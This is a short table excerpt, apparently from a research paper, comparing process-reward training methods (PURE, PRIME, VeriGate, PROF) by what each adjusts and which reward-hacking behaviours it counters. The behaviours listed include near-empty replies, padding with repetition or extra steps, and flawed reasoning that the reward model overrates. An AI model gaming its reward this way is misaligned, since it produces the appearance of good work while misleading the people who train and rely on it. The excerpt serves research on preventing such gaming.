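| PURE, mixed setting | Credit up to the worst step, on every problem | A tenth of the problems in the main runs | Near-empty replies with some PRMs; repetition that ends in a right answer |
| PRIME | Extra token rewards, from a model updated on checked answers | All problems | Bad habits that often accompany right answers |
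| VeriGate | The update when every answer is wrong | All problems | Extra steps on unsolved problems |
| PROF | Which responses the policy trains on | All problems | Right answers with flawed steps that the PRM overrates |
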